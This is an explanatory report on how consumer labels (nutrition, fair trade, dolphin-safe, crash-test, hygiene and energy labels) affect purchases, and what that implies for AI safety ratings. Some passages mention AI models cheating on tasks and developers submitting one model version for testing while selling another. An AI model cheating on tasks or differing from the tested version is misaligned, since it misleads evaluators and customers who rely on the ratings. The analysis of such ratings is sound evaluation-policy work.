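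A large change in sales produced a small change in calories partly because switching between similar cereals saves few calories. Another reason is that the law exempted foods without added sugar, salt or fat. Oats therefore got no warning, although they contain more than 350 calories per 100 grams, and oatmeal was one of the products that gained sales in the model. An AI rating could likewise cause a lot of switching but little improvement in safety if the systems customers switched to were only slightly safer or the rating left out an important risk.

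Experiments that put different labels on the same foods give a fairer comparison. In the French supermarkets, Nutri-Score increased purchases of the healthiest foods significantly more than Nutri-Repère, which left shoppers to interpret four nutrients and a calorie count. Its advantage over the colour-coded Nutri-Couleurs was not statistically significant. *Nutrition Info and Other Front-of-Package Labels and Simulated Food and Beverage Purchases* reports a randomised trial with 5,636 American adults. Labels rating foods from least to most healthy led to healthier choices than the Nutrition Info label that the US Food and Drug Administration proposed. The purchases were simulated, so the difference may not be the same size in real shops.

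The AI ratings differ in the same way. The Frontier Hazard Tracker gives percentages, such as how often a model cheats on tasks, and a buyer has to decide whether 9.5% is acceptable. AILuminate and the AI Safety Index give grades, which are easier to use but hide differences between products with the same grade. Grades could also weaken the incentive to improve. A developer that cut its model's cheating rate from 9% to 6% would get a better grade only if the change crossed a grade boundary, whereas a published percentage would always show the improvement. This problem would be smaller with five grades than with a single pass mark, because five grades have four boundaries and more developers would be close enough to one for a modest improvement to raise their grade.

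## Store trials of fair-trade, organic and environmental labels

Fair-trade and dolphin-safe labels, unlike nutrition labels, describe how food was produced. Coffee drinkers cannot taste whether a farmer received a fair price, so fair pricing is a credence attribute, meaning one that buyers cannot check even after using the product. Most of the benefit also goes to other people or to animals. Customers similarly have difficulty checking an AI model's safeguards against misuse, which mostly protect other people, so these labels are the closest retail comparison with AI safety ratings.

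### Fair-trade coffee in 26 supermarkets

Fair Trade certification guarantees farmers in developing countries a minimum price plus a premium, and prohibits forced and child labour. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports a test of the label in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. The test used the chain's two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, a French roast and a slightly cheaper blend, which customers scooped from bins.

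The researchers paired similar stores and randomly chose one in each pair to put Fair Trade labels on the bins of two coffees for four weeks. The other store used labels of the same size and colour that showed only the supplier's brand. The stores then swapped labels for another four weeks. Both coffees were Fair Trade certified throughout, and their prices did not depend on the label.

Combined sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label. Sales of the French roast's closest unlabelled rival fell by about 9%, so some customers probably switched to the labelled coffee. Total sales of loose coffee rose by only 1.6%, which was not statistically significant.

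In a second experiment, all the stores displayed Fair Trade labels, and the researchers raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound for part of the time. A sign linked the higher price to Fair Trade.

| | French roast | Cheaper blend |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price per pound | $11.99 | $10.99 |
| Change in sales with the Fair Trade label | +8% | +13% |
| Change in sales when the labelled coffee cost $1 more | +2% | −30% |

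Past promotions suggest that such a price increase would normally cut sales of either coffee by about a third. Buyers of the blend reacted much as if it had no label. They liked Fair Trade at no extra charge but would not pay 9% more for it. The estimate for the French roast is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 19%. Even a 12% fall, though, would be much smaller than the normal fall of about a third.

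At the stores' average weekly sales, the price increase would have brought in about $23 more per store from the French roast and $24 less from the blend. A seller could therefore profit from customers' concern for farmers only by charging more for a coffee whose buyers would accept the higher price. An AI developer might likewise find that some customers would pay more for a better safety rating while others would leave over a small price difference.

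Before the experiment, the chain charged no more for Fair Trade coffee than for similar uncertified coffee. Hainmueller and colleagues say this was common among American retailers, partly because certification added so little to the final cost that companies could absorb it. If safety work added as little to an AI developer's costs, it could pay for itself through a small increase in sales, even if no customer would accept a higher price.

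These customers were probably easier to persuade than most. The chain had relatively high prices and supported environmental and social causes. In a survey of about 450 of its shoppers, 90% could identify what the Fair Trade label represented, whereas earlier national surveys found that 23% to 39% of Americans recognised the logo. However, the trial took place during a severe recession, when people may have been unusually sensitive to price.

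Labels can also appeal to some groups more than others. In *Buying Green*, Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015) ran trials with the clothing company Gap to test labels about a programme to reduce water pollution from laundering jeans. The labels substantially increased sales among female shoppers.

### Organic labels and benefits to the buyer

Trials of organic labels are harder to interpret, because many people buy organic food hoping it is healthier or tastes better. Higher sales may therefore reflect self-interest as well as concern for the environment.

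Galarraga and Markandya, cited by Hainmueller and colleagues, estimated that British supermarkets charged about 11% more for coffee with a fair-trade, organic or shade-grown label. But stores set the prices, so the premium doesn't show how many customers were willing to pay it. The estimate also combines the three labels, so it can't separate customers' concern for farmers or the environment from their hopes of better coffee.

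An AI safety rating that combined protection against data leaks with safeguards against terrorism would raise the same problem.

### Dolphin-safe tuna

In the eastern tropical Pacific, large yellowfin tuna often swim with dolphins. Fishing crews used to look for the dolphins and surround both with a net, which could kill the dolphins. After a television broadcast of dolphins dying this way and calls for a boycott, the three largest tuna canners in the American market announced a dolphin-safe labelling policy in April 1990, and others soon followed.

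Teisl, Roe and Hicks (2002), in *Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market?*, used monthly supermarket sales from April 1988 to December 1995 to estimate the label's effect on demand. They measured tuna's share of spending on a group of foods that also included luncheon meat, other canned seafood and canned red meat. The broadcast reduced tuna's share by about 0.7 percentage points over the following three months. The label eventually raised it by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the version of the model, roughly offsetting that loss.

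In the best-fitting version of the model, the label took about 18 months to reach its full effect. Teisl and colleagues suggest that shoppers needed time to notice and believe the label. Two earlier studies, each with only 30 months of data after the label appeared, had found no significant effect. Researchers who looked only at the weeks after an AI rating came out could also miss a slow response.

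Almost all canned tuna sold after 1990 carried the label, so Teisl and colleagues had no unlabelled tuna for comparison. They could not fully separate the label's effect from that of the news that canners had changed their suppliers' fishing methods. In one version of the model, the effect on tuna's share was significant only at the 10% level.

They estimated that the label was worth between half a cent and 1.3 cents a month to the average household, or about $6 million to $15 million a year across the country. These figures cover only what people would pay to avoid contributing to dolphin deaths through their own tuna purchases, and leave out the value that people who don't buy tuna place on saving dolphins.

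Dolphin deaths fell from more than 100,000 a year in the 1960s and early 1970s, for the American fleet alone, to fewer than 5,000 a year by the late 1990s. The label did not cause all of this decline, because laws and preventive measures on boats had begun to reduce deaths long before it existed. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service cautions that labelling alone may not achieve environmental goals.

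### Whether farmers gain from fair trade

Shoppers' willingness to buy labelled coffee shows that they believe the label does some good, but it is weaker evidence that the label actually does. In 2012, the Fair Trade programme had more than 1.3 million farmers and paid their communities about $103 million in premiums, or roughly $79 per farmer. The premium for coffee was 20 cents a pound, while the labelled coffees in the trial sold for $11 to $13 a pound. Farmers could also gain from the guaranteed minimum price, but only when the market price was lower.

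Hainmueller and colleagues reviewed the evidence on what producers gained from certification and found only crude assessments. Some were case studies of certified farmers. Others compared certified and uncertified farmers without accounting for other differences between them. If better-organised farmers were more likely to seek certification, for example, they might have earned more than the others even without it.

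The same problem would arise if researchers found that highly rated AI systems caused fewer accidents. Careful developers might both seek good ratings and build safer systems, so researchers would need to separate the effect of the rating from differences that already existed.

### How inspectors keep a label honest

When buyers cannot check a label's claim themselves, its reliability depends on someone else's checks. Fair Trade's inspectors visit producers and examine contracts. They also monitor the companies that handle the coffee between farm and shop, because a trader could otherwise mix in uncertified beans.

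A 1990 American law allowed tuna to be labeled "dolphin safe" only if an approved observer on the boat verified that the crew had not set nets around dolphins at any time during the trip. Congress later allowed crews to use the label even if they surrounded dolphins, as long as none died, and to qualify one net at a time if they stored the dolphin-safe tuna separately. According to Fagundes Cezar's *Politics of Dolphin-Safe Tuna in the United States*, this change was later partly reversed. Shoppers would have had trouble following these changes because the words on the can could stay the same.

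Earth Island Institute, the environmental group behind the original dolphin footage, attributes the label's success to clear rules, verification and consequences. The group has an interest in presenting its campaign as a success, but the explanation is plausible.

Inspections do not prevent every misuse of labels. CosmeticOBS reports that French regulators have found companies that displayed a label without belonging to its scheme, or advertised a certification without meeting its conditions. Others made environmental claims based on a label that guaranteed only the absence of substances harmful to people. Green claims without independent checks can be even less reliable. A 2020 European Commission study, summarised by EUbusiness, found that 53.3% of the environmental claims it examined were vague, misleading or unfounded, and 40% were completely unsubstantiated. The Commission also identified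 about 230 green labels, which varied widely in reliability.

AI raters would also need something like a chain of custody to check that customers were getting the system the raters had tested. A developer might submit one version of a model for testing and sell another, or change its safety filter afterwards. Even with that check, an AI evaluator can only sample a model's behaviour, unlike an observer on a fishing boat, who can see where the crew puts the net.

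### The European Union's limits on self-made labels

Since 27 September 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) has restricted the environmental claims companies can make to consumers. A company may display a voluntary label about a product's environmental or social qualities only if a public authority established the label or it is based on a certification scheme. Mayer Brown's *The EU Directive On Empowering Consumers For The Green Transition* (2026) explains that the scheme must meet minimum conditions for transparency and credibility.

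The directive also bans vague claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the seller can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. Sellers cannot use emissions offsets to justify calling a product climate neutral. Specific claims that a company can support, such as the percentage of recycled material in a jacket, remain legal, according to Mondaq's *The EU EmpCo Directive*.

The official organic logo remains available under its own rules. According to OKdiario's *Desde el 27 de septiembre cambian en la UE las reglas*, food carrying it must contain at least 95% organic ingredients and be certified by an authorised body, whose code must appear beside the logo.

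Before the rules applied, Worthington warned in *Are businesses prepared for the EU's ban on non-certified Sustainability Labels?* that companies displaying uncertified labels risk fines and court orders. There is no transition period, even for products already in shops, though national authorities can be lenient about old stock. Enforcement depends on national law, and many governments were late in adopting the rules. The Brussels Times reported in *EU launches legal action as countries miss key green, health policy deadlines* that the European Commission began legal action against 20 member states in May 2026. Mayer Brown counted nine states without national rules on 27 September, while Mondaq listed eight, and the two lists differed somewhat.

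A separate proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would have set more detailed requirements for evidence and verification. It stalled in summer 2025, according to Legal 500's *Talk Green, Prove Green* (2026).

These rules may not stop an AI developer from awarding itself a safety badge. The social characteristics listed in the directive include working conditions, human rights and animal welfare, but it is unclear whether they include the safety of an AI model. The directive also covers only sales to consumers, so it would not normally apply to a badge in a sales pitch to a bank.

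### A premium in a small part of the market

By 2009, Fair Trade coffee made up just over 3% of the American retail coffee market and close to 20% of the specialty coffee market. American sales of all Fair Trade goods reached about $1.4 billion in 2011, or less than $5 per person. In *The Socially Conscious Consumer?*, Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015) describe the market for ethically differentiated goods as small, even though survey respondents say they care deeply about working conditions.

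A label can substantially raise sales of the products that carry it and still change the market very little. If labelled coffee had 3% of the market and its sales rose by 10% entirely at the expense of other coffee, its share would rise to only 3.3%. Fair Trade sales in the United States grew by almost 40% a year between 1999 and 2008, but from a very low starting point.

The tuna market changed much more completely because the largest canners adopted the dolphin-safe label together, so even shoppers who had never thought about dolphins bought dolphin-safe tuna. If customers' concern about AI safety resembled their concern about coffee farmers, a highly rated developer might profit from a minority of buyers while most people kept using less safe systems. Most people would get safer systems only if the largest developers raised their own standards, as the canners did under the threat of a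 boycott.

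## Sales after safety ratings of cars and restaurants

Crash-test ratings mostly measure how well a car protects the buyer and their passengers, so buyers have a self-interested reason to use them. The ratings have existed since the 1970s, and carmakers advertise good results. If even these ratings had no effect on sales, there would be little reason to expect ratings of AI safeguards that mainly protect strangers to have much effect on customers' choices.

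### Two American crash ratings

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) awards new cars one to five stars. GAO's *Opportunities Exist to Enhance NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the programme as it was then. The agency ran a frontal crash, a side crash and a rollover test. Its crash tests were 5 miles an hour faster than the compulsory safety tests, which made differences between cars easier to see. For each crash, it converted measurements from the dummies into a probability of serious injury, which determined the number of stars.

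The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that car insurers fund, runs its own crash tests and grades the results good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Cars that meet a set of minimum grades receive its Top Safety Pick award. IIHS told the auditors it thought the public found words clearer than stars. A consumer group likewise said that most people associate stars with hotels and would be quite happy to stay in a three-star one.

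### Sales figures from dealers

In August 2012, IIHS published the first results of a demanding new test in which only the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier. The Volvo S60 did well. *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test* (Cicchino, 2012) reported interviews with managers at 206 of the 314 Volvo dealerships in the United States. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* (Cicchino, 2013) repeated the survey with 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships after IIHS tested small SUVs. The table compares sales in the week before each announcement with sales in the week after.

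| Model | Result | Change in the model's sales | Change in the whole brand's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo S60, 2012 | Good | +41% | +18% |
| Subaru Forester, 2013 | Good | +14% | +11% |
| Jeep Patriot, 2013 | Poor | −2% | +1% |

IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013) is weak evidence for the claim by the institute's president, Adrian Lund, that "safety sells." The figures cover two weeks and come only from dealers who chose to provide them. If S60 sales rose by 41% for one week and then returned to normal, the year's total would rise by only about 0.8%. The Volvo survey also had no other brand for comparison, so a discount that began in the same week could explain some of the increase. IIHS also had an interest in finding that its own ratings influenced sales.

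The difference between the Forester and the Patriot is more informative, because IIHS announced both results on the same day. The Forester's good result seems to have attracted buyers, while the Patriot's poor one seems to have put off very few, as with Nutri-Score in French supermarkets. This is possibly because Subaru dealers could use their result in a sales pitch, while Jeep dealers had good reason not to mention theirs. Among Subaru dealers, 77% said customers had brought up the brand's recent crash tests, compared with 12% of Jeep dealers.

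### Registrations and national sales

Sales records avoid most of these problems but raise another one, because a safe car may also be better in other ways. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, dealt with this by using changes in IIHS's award requirements. In 2017, a car could win with any headlights, but in 2018 it needed headlights that IIHS graded at least acceptable. The same car, with marginal headlights but meeting every other requirement, would have qualified under the 2017 rules but not under the 2018 rules.

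IIHS also began to require automatic crash prevention for its awards in 2016 and front-passenger protection in a small-overlap crash in 2019. Duong and Scott asked whether vehicles with the same test results sold better in years when those results earned an award than in years when they did not. They accounted for lasting differences between models and for each brand's popularity in each city and year. Their data cover about 5.3 million new vehicles registered in Texas between 2014 and 2019.

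With test results held constant, models with an award sold about 11% more. For a model with the average market share of 0.6%, that would raise its share to about 0.67%. A simpler comparison that did not hold test results constant gave about 16%, so some of the apparent benefit of an award came from other differences between cars. The 11% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 22%.

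This figure includes the effect of advertising, because makers and dealers promote the awards. It therefore overstates how much buyers respond to a rating they come across on their own, but it is a reasonable guide to an award's value to a carmaker. It does not measure how many buyers care about awards. Every buyer might be 11% more likely to choose a model with an award, or 13% of buyers might be about 85% more likely to choose it while the rest ignore awards.

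The evidence for the government's star ratings is less clear. A table in Duong and Scott's appendix shows that five-star cars sold 12% to 14% more than others, with most of the estimates statistically significant. The accompanying text gives 8% to 9% and describes none of the estimates as significant.

*Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) also found that the IIHS award increased demand, using monthly US sales from 2013 to 2017. Buyers seemed to respond to the award but not to the more detailed grades behind it. The award can be misleading, because a car that barely meets every requirement gets it, while a car that does extremely well on most tests but narrowly misses one requirement does not.

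Liu and colleagues then simulated what would happen if IIHS replaced the award with a precise score based on each car's estimated risk of driver death. With the same cars on sale at the same prices, enough buyers would switch to safer cars to reduce deaths by 7.4%. The reduction would be 5.2% if carmakers adjusted their prices, partly because less safe cars would become cheaper. Keeping a simple award but giving it to the third of cars with the best scores would reduce deaths by 3.8% at current prices.

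These simulations assume that buyers would respond to a precise score as strongly as they do to an award. The food trials cast some doubt on this, since Nutri-Score's grades changed purchases more than Nutri-Repère's detailed figures did. Still, the result for the redesigned award suggests that a rater can achieve a lot by choosing better criteria, without making the rating harder to understand.

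### When nearly every car gets four or five stars

The US government's star ratings became much less useful to buyers as cars improved. NHTSA conducted 49 frontal and 18 side crash tests in 2004, and more than 95% resulted in four or five stars, so manufacturers had little to gain from making a highly rated car safer. GAO concluded that the programme had to change to stay relevant.

Cars with high scores were not always safe in other kinds of crash. IIHS gave its lowest grade for side impacts to 27 vehicles, mainly because they had no side airbags. NHTSA had given 21 of those vehicles four or five stars. IIHS hit cars with a tall barrier that represented an SUV, while NHTSA used a lower barrier and left head injuries out of its star ratings.

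NHTSA made its tests tougher in 2011 by adding a crash into a pole, a smaller dummy and more measures of injury, but high ratings soon became the norm again. In *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity*, Fu and Lee (2022) studied crashes in Maryland between 2015 and 2020 involving passenger cars from model years 2011 to 2020. More than 90% of the cars had at least four stars. They also found that women were more likely than men to be seriously injured in cars with the same rating, so one rating can mean different levels of protection for different people.

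IIHS avoids this bunching at the top by making its award harder to win. About a third of the car models in Liu and colleagues' data had one. But the award's meaning changes from year to year, and Liu and colleagues think a typical buyer may not know this. Raters of AI models will have to make the same choice as models improve. If they keep the standard fixed, most models may eventually get top grades, but if they raise it, a model's grade can fall even though the model is as safe as before.

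### How carmakers changed their designs

In the first year of the small-overlap test, introduced in 2012, the average score was about "marginal". Carmakers responded by changing the structure of 97 models, and by 2016 three quarters of them were graded good.

IIHS crash tests made cars safer, but mainly in the ways that IIHS measured. IIHS suspected that carmakers were strengthening only the driver's side, the side it tested. It confirmed this in a small sample of cars and began testing the passenger's side in 2017. Cars with a passenger-side rating that year averaged 2.3 on that side and 3.4 on the driver's side, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (good).

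Liu and colleagues found a further sign of this in side-impact tests. For two of the four measures they examined, including how far the car's central pillar is pushed towards the driver's seat, results clustered just inside the limits for better grades. Chilean cereal makers similarly reduced calories to just below the limit for a warning label.

Carmakers can't respond quickly to safety ratings, because most improvements have to wait for a major redesign, which happens about every five years. Newly redesigned models that had no award gained one about 14% of the time, compared with 3% for other models. AI developers release new models much more often, so researchers studying AI ratings might not have to wait as long to see developers respond.

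Better crash test results seem to have saved lives. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014) examined fatal crashes before and after IIHS introduced its first frontal crash test in 1995. Drivers' risk of death in head-on collisions showed no trend among cars redesigned before 1995, but later redesigns became steadily safer. The trend implies that driver deaths in such collisions fell by 10% between 1991 and 2011, about a fifth of the total decline. Other factors, such as new safety laws, could have caused some of that improvement. But manufacturers made major redesigns to an unusually large number of cars in 1995, which suggests that they were preparing for the test.

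A rough calculation suggests that buyers' switching had a much smaller effect. If a third of cars sold have an award, and the award raises their sales by 11% relative to other cars, their market share rises from 33.3% to 35.7%. Liu and colleagues report 7.88 driver deaths per million vehicles each quarter for models with an award and 9.95 for those without. If the cars themselves account for the whole difference, this change in market share would reduce average deaths by about 0.5%.

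Even that may be too high, because careful drivers seem to prefer cars with an award. Liu and colleagues estimate that driving habits alone make drivers of these cars about 22% less likely to die. Cautious companies that supervise their AI systems closely could likewise make the models they choose look safer than they are.

Redesign had the larger effect, but carmakers probably improved their designs partly to win sales, since they told GAO's auditors that test results had become an important marketing tool. An 11% increase in sales is a strong incentive for a carmaker, even though only a few percent of all buyers switch to safer cars.

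### People outside the car

Crash ratings have done less for people outside the car, and may have harmed some of them. A heavy vehicle needs a stiffer structure than a light one to do well in a frontal test, because it has more energy to absorb. Some of the experts GAO consulted said this stiffness made large vehicles more dangerous to others. A 2003 NHTSA study found that frontal collisions between a car and a light truck or van killed almost four times as many people in the car as in the larger vehicle.

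A heavier vehicle protects its own occupants better but puts people in other vehicles at greater risk. In Duong and Scott's data on Texas crashes, each extra 1,000 pounds in the other vehicle raised the risk of a death by about 31%. Frontal crash ratings don't reflect the protection that extra weight gives, because the test drives each car into a fixed barrier, which is like hitting another car of the same weight. Buyers can therefore compare these ratings only between cars of similar weight.

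Accounting for vehicle weight would make the ratings more accurate for buyers, but Duong and Scott argue that it would be bad for society. They estimate that, if the award reflected the benefit of weight, demand for a vehicle would rise by about 20% for each additional 1,000 pounds. New vehicles would become heavier and put people in older, lighter ones at greater risk, and the additional traffic deaths would cost about $213 million a year.

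These figures are unreliable because they depend on an estimate that an award reduces the risk of a death by 0.18 percentage points in crashes where the average risk is 0.11%, which can't be literally true. The underlying argument is still sound, because accurate information about their own risks can lead buyers to increase the risks to other people. Similarly, a rating of AI agents that counted only their owners' losses could favour agents that passed those losses on to others.

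Pedestrians are an even clearer case of third-party harm, since they gain nothing from the protection a car gives its occupants. In 2005, Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, gave cars one rating for front and side crashes combined and a separate rating for pedestrian protection. Fu and Lee cite research by Strandroth and colleagues in which pedestrians had less severe injuries when the car that hit them had a better pedestrian rating. But buyers could ignore that rating and still choose a car with top marks for protecting its occupants.

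In 2009, Euro NCAP moved to a single overall rating. Adult-occupant protection initially counted for half of the score and pedestrian protection for a fifth, so raising a car's pedestrian score from 30% to 60% added six percentage points to its overall score, as much as raising its adult-occupant score from 80% to 92%. Carmakers that wanted a high rating to attract buyers therefore had a reason to protect pedestrians too, even if no buyer cared about them.

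AI raters could do the same by combining protection of customers' data and safeguards against misuse into one rating. Customers who wanted their data protected would then reward developers for both. But an overall rating can hide a serious weakness, which is why NHTSA officials were wary of one when GAO's auditors spoke to them. Raters could reduce this risk by setting a minimum score for each part.

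The American programme had no pedestrian test in 2005, and adding one has been difficult. According to *Why NHTSA's 5-Star Ratings*, from the consumer website Informed for Life, a 2021 law required NHTSA to include pedestrian protection, and the agency planned to start with model-year 2026 vehicles. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, objected that its members did not have enough time to prepare. It has been more positive about the tests of automatic emergency braking and other crash-avoidance technology that the programme added in 2024.

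### Restaurant hygiene grades

Hygiene grades also protect the buyer, and they have an advantage over most crash ratings because customers see them on the way in. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced window cards showing each restaurant's health inspection grade. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that demand became more sensitive to hygiene and that inspection scores rose. They also estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20%. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain all of this drop, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had improved their hygiene.

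For years this was a leading example of a rating that worked. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reanalysed the effect on illness with more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors had to report, and the fall in illness no longer appeared to be due to the grades. A very large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the cards came in, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The original method also showed a similar improvement in other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading.

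The reanalysis challenges the claim that grades made people healthier, but it doesn't challenge the finding that customers responded to the grades. It also weakens the case that restaurants became cleaner, because the other main evidence for that is the rise in inspection scores. Inspectors may be reluctant to deny a restaurant an A over a point or two when the grade will be posted in the window.

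## Appliance purchases under energy labels

Refrigerators in the European Union have carried an energy label since 1995. By the late 2010s, every refrigerator that shops could legally stock had one of the top three grades, so the EU reset the scale in March 2021. The reset changed products' grades even though the products stayed the same, and researchers have sales records from before and after it.

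Buyers follow energy labels partly out of self-interest, as they do crash ratings, because an efficient refrigerator lowers their electricity bills. It also lowers emissions, which benefits other people.

### How the label grades appliances

The grade depends on an index that compares an appliance's electricity use with a reference figure for its size and type:

index = 100 × measured annual use / reference annual use.

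Under the current rules, a refrigerator with an index below 41 gets an A, and one at 125 or above gets a G. Each boundary is about 25% higher than the one before it, so a model at one boundary has to use about a fifth less electricity to reach the next better one. The reference figure allows for size, so a large refrigerator can have a better grade than a small one and still use more power.

The original scale also ran from A to G. As refrigerators improved, the EU added new grades above A instead of making an A harder to get. Refrigerators with an A+ or A++ appeared in 2003, and a 2010 directive extended the scale to A+++. According to *Revising EU energy label*, the decision to add these grades for all product types came at the last minute. Consumer and environmental groups criticised the decision, and the industry was not satisfied with it either.

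The EU was also tightening its minimum standards, and from 2014 it banned the sale of new refrigerators below A+. That made A+ the worst legal grade, but the label still showed four lower ones and coloured A+ green. A shopper could easily have mistaken one of the least efficient refrigerators on sale for one of the best.

### Survey experiments on the two scales

Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012), in *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco-labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice*, tested the plus grades before they came into use. They asked Germans to make hypothetical choices between televisions and found that energy efficiency mattered less to people who saw the scale with plus grades. Sustainable Brands' *How to design eco labels to influence consumers* reports that the rating influenced choices over 10% more with the A–G scale.

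The two groups had only 90 and 97 people, and the plus grades were new to them. Faure, Guetlein and Schleich (2021), in *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences*, point out that this unfamiliarity may explain part of the result. They ran a larger experiment on the return to the A–G scale, with 1,099 people in Germany. Participants imagined that their refrigerator had broken down and chose between pairs of replacements, which differed in price, size, warranty, customer rating and energy grade. One group saw grades of A+, A++ and A+++, another saw the same refrigerators graded G, E and B, and a third saw both labels.

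People would pay €331 more for the best grade than for the worst with the old label, and €564 more with the new one. At typical market prices, the new label would raise the top grade's share of purchases from 37% to 53%. The value people placed on the middle grade did not change significantly. Faure and colleagues suggest that people saw a larger difference between B and G than between A+++ and A+. They also suggest that colour mattered, since all three old grades were green but only the B was green on the new label.

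People who saw both the old and new energy labels valued the top grade no more than those who saw only the old one. Faure and colleagues think the people who saw both may have dismissed the inconsistent information.

### Purchases after March 2021

*The Effect of Energy Efficiency Relabeling on Purchase Decisions* (Böning, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) covers online purchases from nine retailers in Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy. Before the relabeling, the data included 186 models graded A+++, 559 A++ and 314 A+. Afterwards, 34 models were graded A, B or C, 130 D, 380 E, 511 F and 62 G. The new scale spread the models over more grades, but 80% of them were graded E or F.

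The researchers excluded a 12-week transition and compared the six months before it with the six months after. The share of purchases going to models relabelled F or G fell by about 10 percentage points. Many of these models had previously been rated A++, and buyers had apparently not realised how inefficient they were. The new label therefore seems to have put people off the worst-rated products, whereas Nutri-Score hardly reduced purchases of the worst-rated foods in French supermarkets.

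Under the rescaled label, an A+++ refrigerator could become anything from a B to an F. If buyers had taken the letters at face value, a model that fell from A+++ to C should have lost sales. Böning and colleagues found no significant change in the share of purchases going to models graded A to D, which suggests that buyers compared refrigerators with one another rather than with what a C used to mean. But the estimate is imprecise and combines four grades, so models that became a C could still have had a modest loss in sales.

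These results are preliminary. All the retailers had to switch at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and lockdowns may have changed who was shopping online. The data also don't record which label a buyer saw. Retailers had about three weeks to replace the old labels, but archived web pages suggest that the new ones took another 8 to 12 weeks to cover about three quarters of models.

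*How Effective are Energy Labels?* (Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven, 2025) uses broader sales records from Belgium, France, Germany and Poland to estimate what buyers would pay for each grade. Its German figures are surprisingly close to the survey's.

| Improvement in grade | Survey, Germany | Sales records, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| A+ to A++ | €116 | €111 |
| A+ to A+++ | €331 | €297 |
| G to E | €116 | €186 |
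| G to the best grade studied | €564 (B) | €525 (C) |

Hypothetical bias seems to have been small here, although the sales figures may include the value of other qualities common in efficient refrigerators. The survey was worse at predicting how many people would switch. It implied a 16-point gain for the top grade, but Böning and colleagues found no significant gain even for A to D combined. Real shoppers had few models rated B or C to choose from, and some would have seen both labels while they shopped.

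### Separating the label from minimum standards

Doganoglu and colleagues found that, after allowing for size and features, the average refrigerator sold in December 2022 used 3.3% to 4.2% less electricity than the average sold in March 2021. They do not attribute this drop to the new label. Stricter minimum standards took effect on the same day as the label, and electricity prices rose during the period.

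The same problem affects research on earlier changes. In *How effective are EU MEPS and energy labels for cold appliances*, Schleich, Durand and Brugger estimated that labels and minimum standards together raised the market share of refrigerators graded A+ or better by 15 to 38 percentage points. That share was already growing by 5 to 10 points a year without them, so a before-and-after comparison over four years would have overstated the policies' effect by 20 to 40 points.

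Böning and colleagues partly avoided this problem by counting only models that were available both before and after the reset. The fall in purchases of F and G models therefore can't simply reflect the removal of banned products, though people who would have bought those products had to choose something else.

Doganoglu and colleagues instead simulated the new label without the new standards. They assumed that buyers know the average electricity use for each grade but not the exact use of each model, so a scale that sorts models more finely gives buyers better information. They applied the new grades to the refrigerators on sale in February 2021, the last month of the old label. For comparison, they also simulated a ban that required every F and G model to meet the E standard, and a scheme that taxed inefficient refrigerators and subsidised efficient ones.

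| | F and G share of sales, March 2021 | Change in electricity use: new label | Change in electricity use: tax and subsidy | Change in electricity use: ban on F and G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 58% | −1.8% | −4.7% | −12.7% |
| France | 74% | −0.7% | −3.4% | −15.5% |
| Germany | 42% | −2.2% | −4.3% | −9.6% |
| Poland | 60% | −1.9% | −1.8% | −13.5% |

The label had a small effect partly because many buyers gave little weight to running costs. Belgians chose as if a euro of future electricity costs were worth 34 cents under the old label and 47 cents under the new one. The figure rose slightly in France and Germany and fell slightly in Poland, where it was already about 80 cents.

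The ban saved at least four times as much electricity as the label in every country, but it raised average prices by 6% to 9%. The comparison may slightly understate the label's savings, because the simulation leaves out any redesign that the label might encourage. The estimates also depend heavily on the model. An earlier draft, *The Impact of the New EU Energy Label 2021 on Energy Consumption* (2025), instead simulated keeping the old label until December 2022. It found that electricity use would have been 18.8% higher in Belgium but 5.8% lower in Poland. The Belgian increase came mainly from a predicted rise in the number of refrigerators sold.

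### Letters, stars and running costs

The EU label shows a letter grade and annual electricity use. The letter is easier to interpret, but only the electricity figure, which is continuous, shows differences between appliances in the same class.

Energy labels seem to influence buyers more when they show running costs in money. *Consumer Inattention, Heuristic Thinking and the Role of Energy Labels* (Andor, Gerster and Sommer, 2016) reports an experiment with about 5,000 households in which adding annual running costs to the EU label led to more efficient choices. In the UK government's *Exploring the effect of energy labels on consumer shopping decisions*, replacing kilowatt-hours with lifetime running costs raised hypothetical choices of the more efficient product by 5% to 14%. AI safety scores are more like kilowatt-hours, because a buyer who learns that 2.3% of attacks succeed still has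 to guess what those attacks would cost.

The cost shown on a label also has to be accurate for the buyer. American appliance labels use national averages, but a typical room air conditioner costs about $28 a year to run in Washington state and $316 in Florida. In *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?*, Davis and Metcalf (2014) asked 2,440 Americans to make hypothetical choices between air conditioners. Half saw the national figures and half saw figures for their own state.

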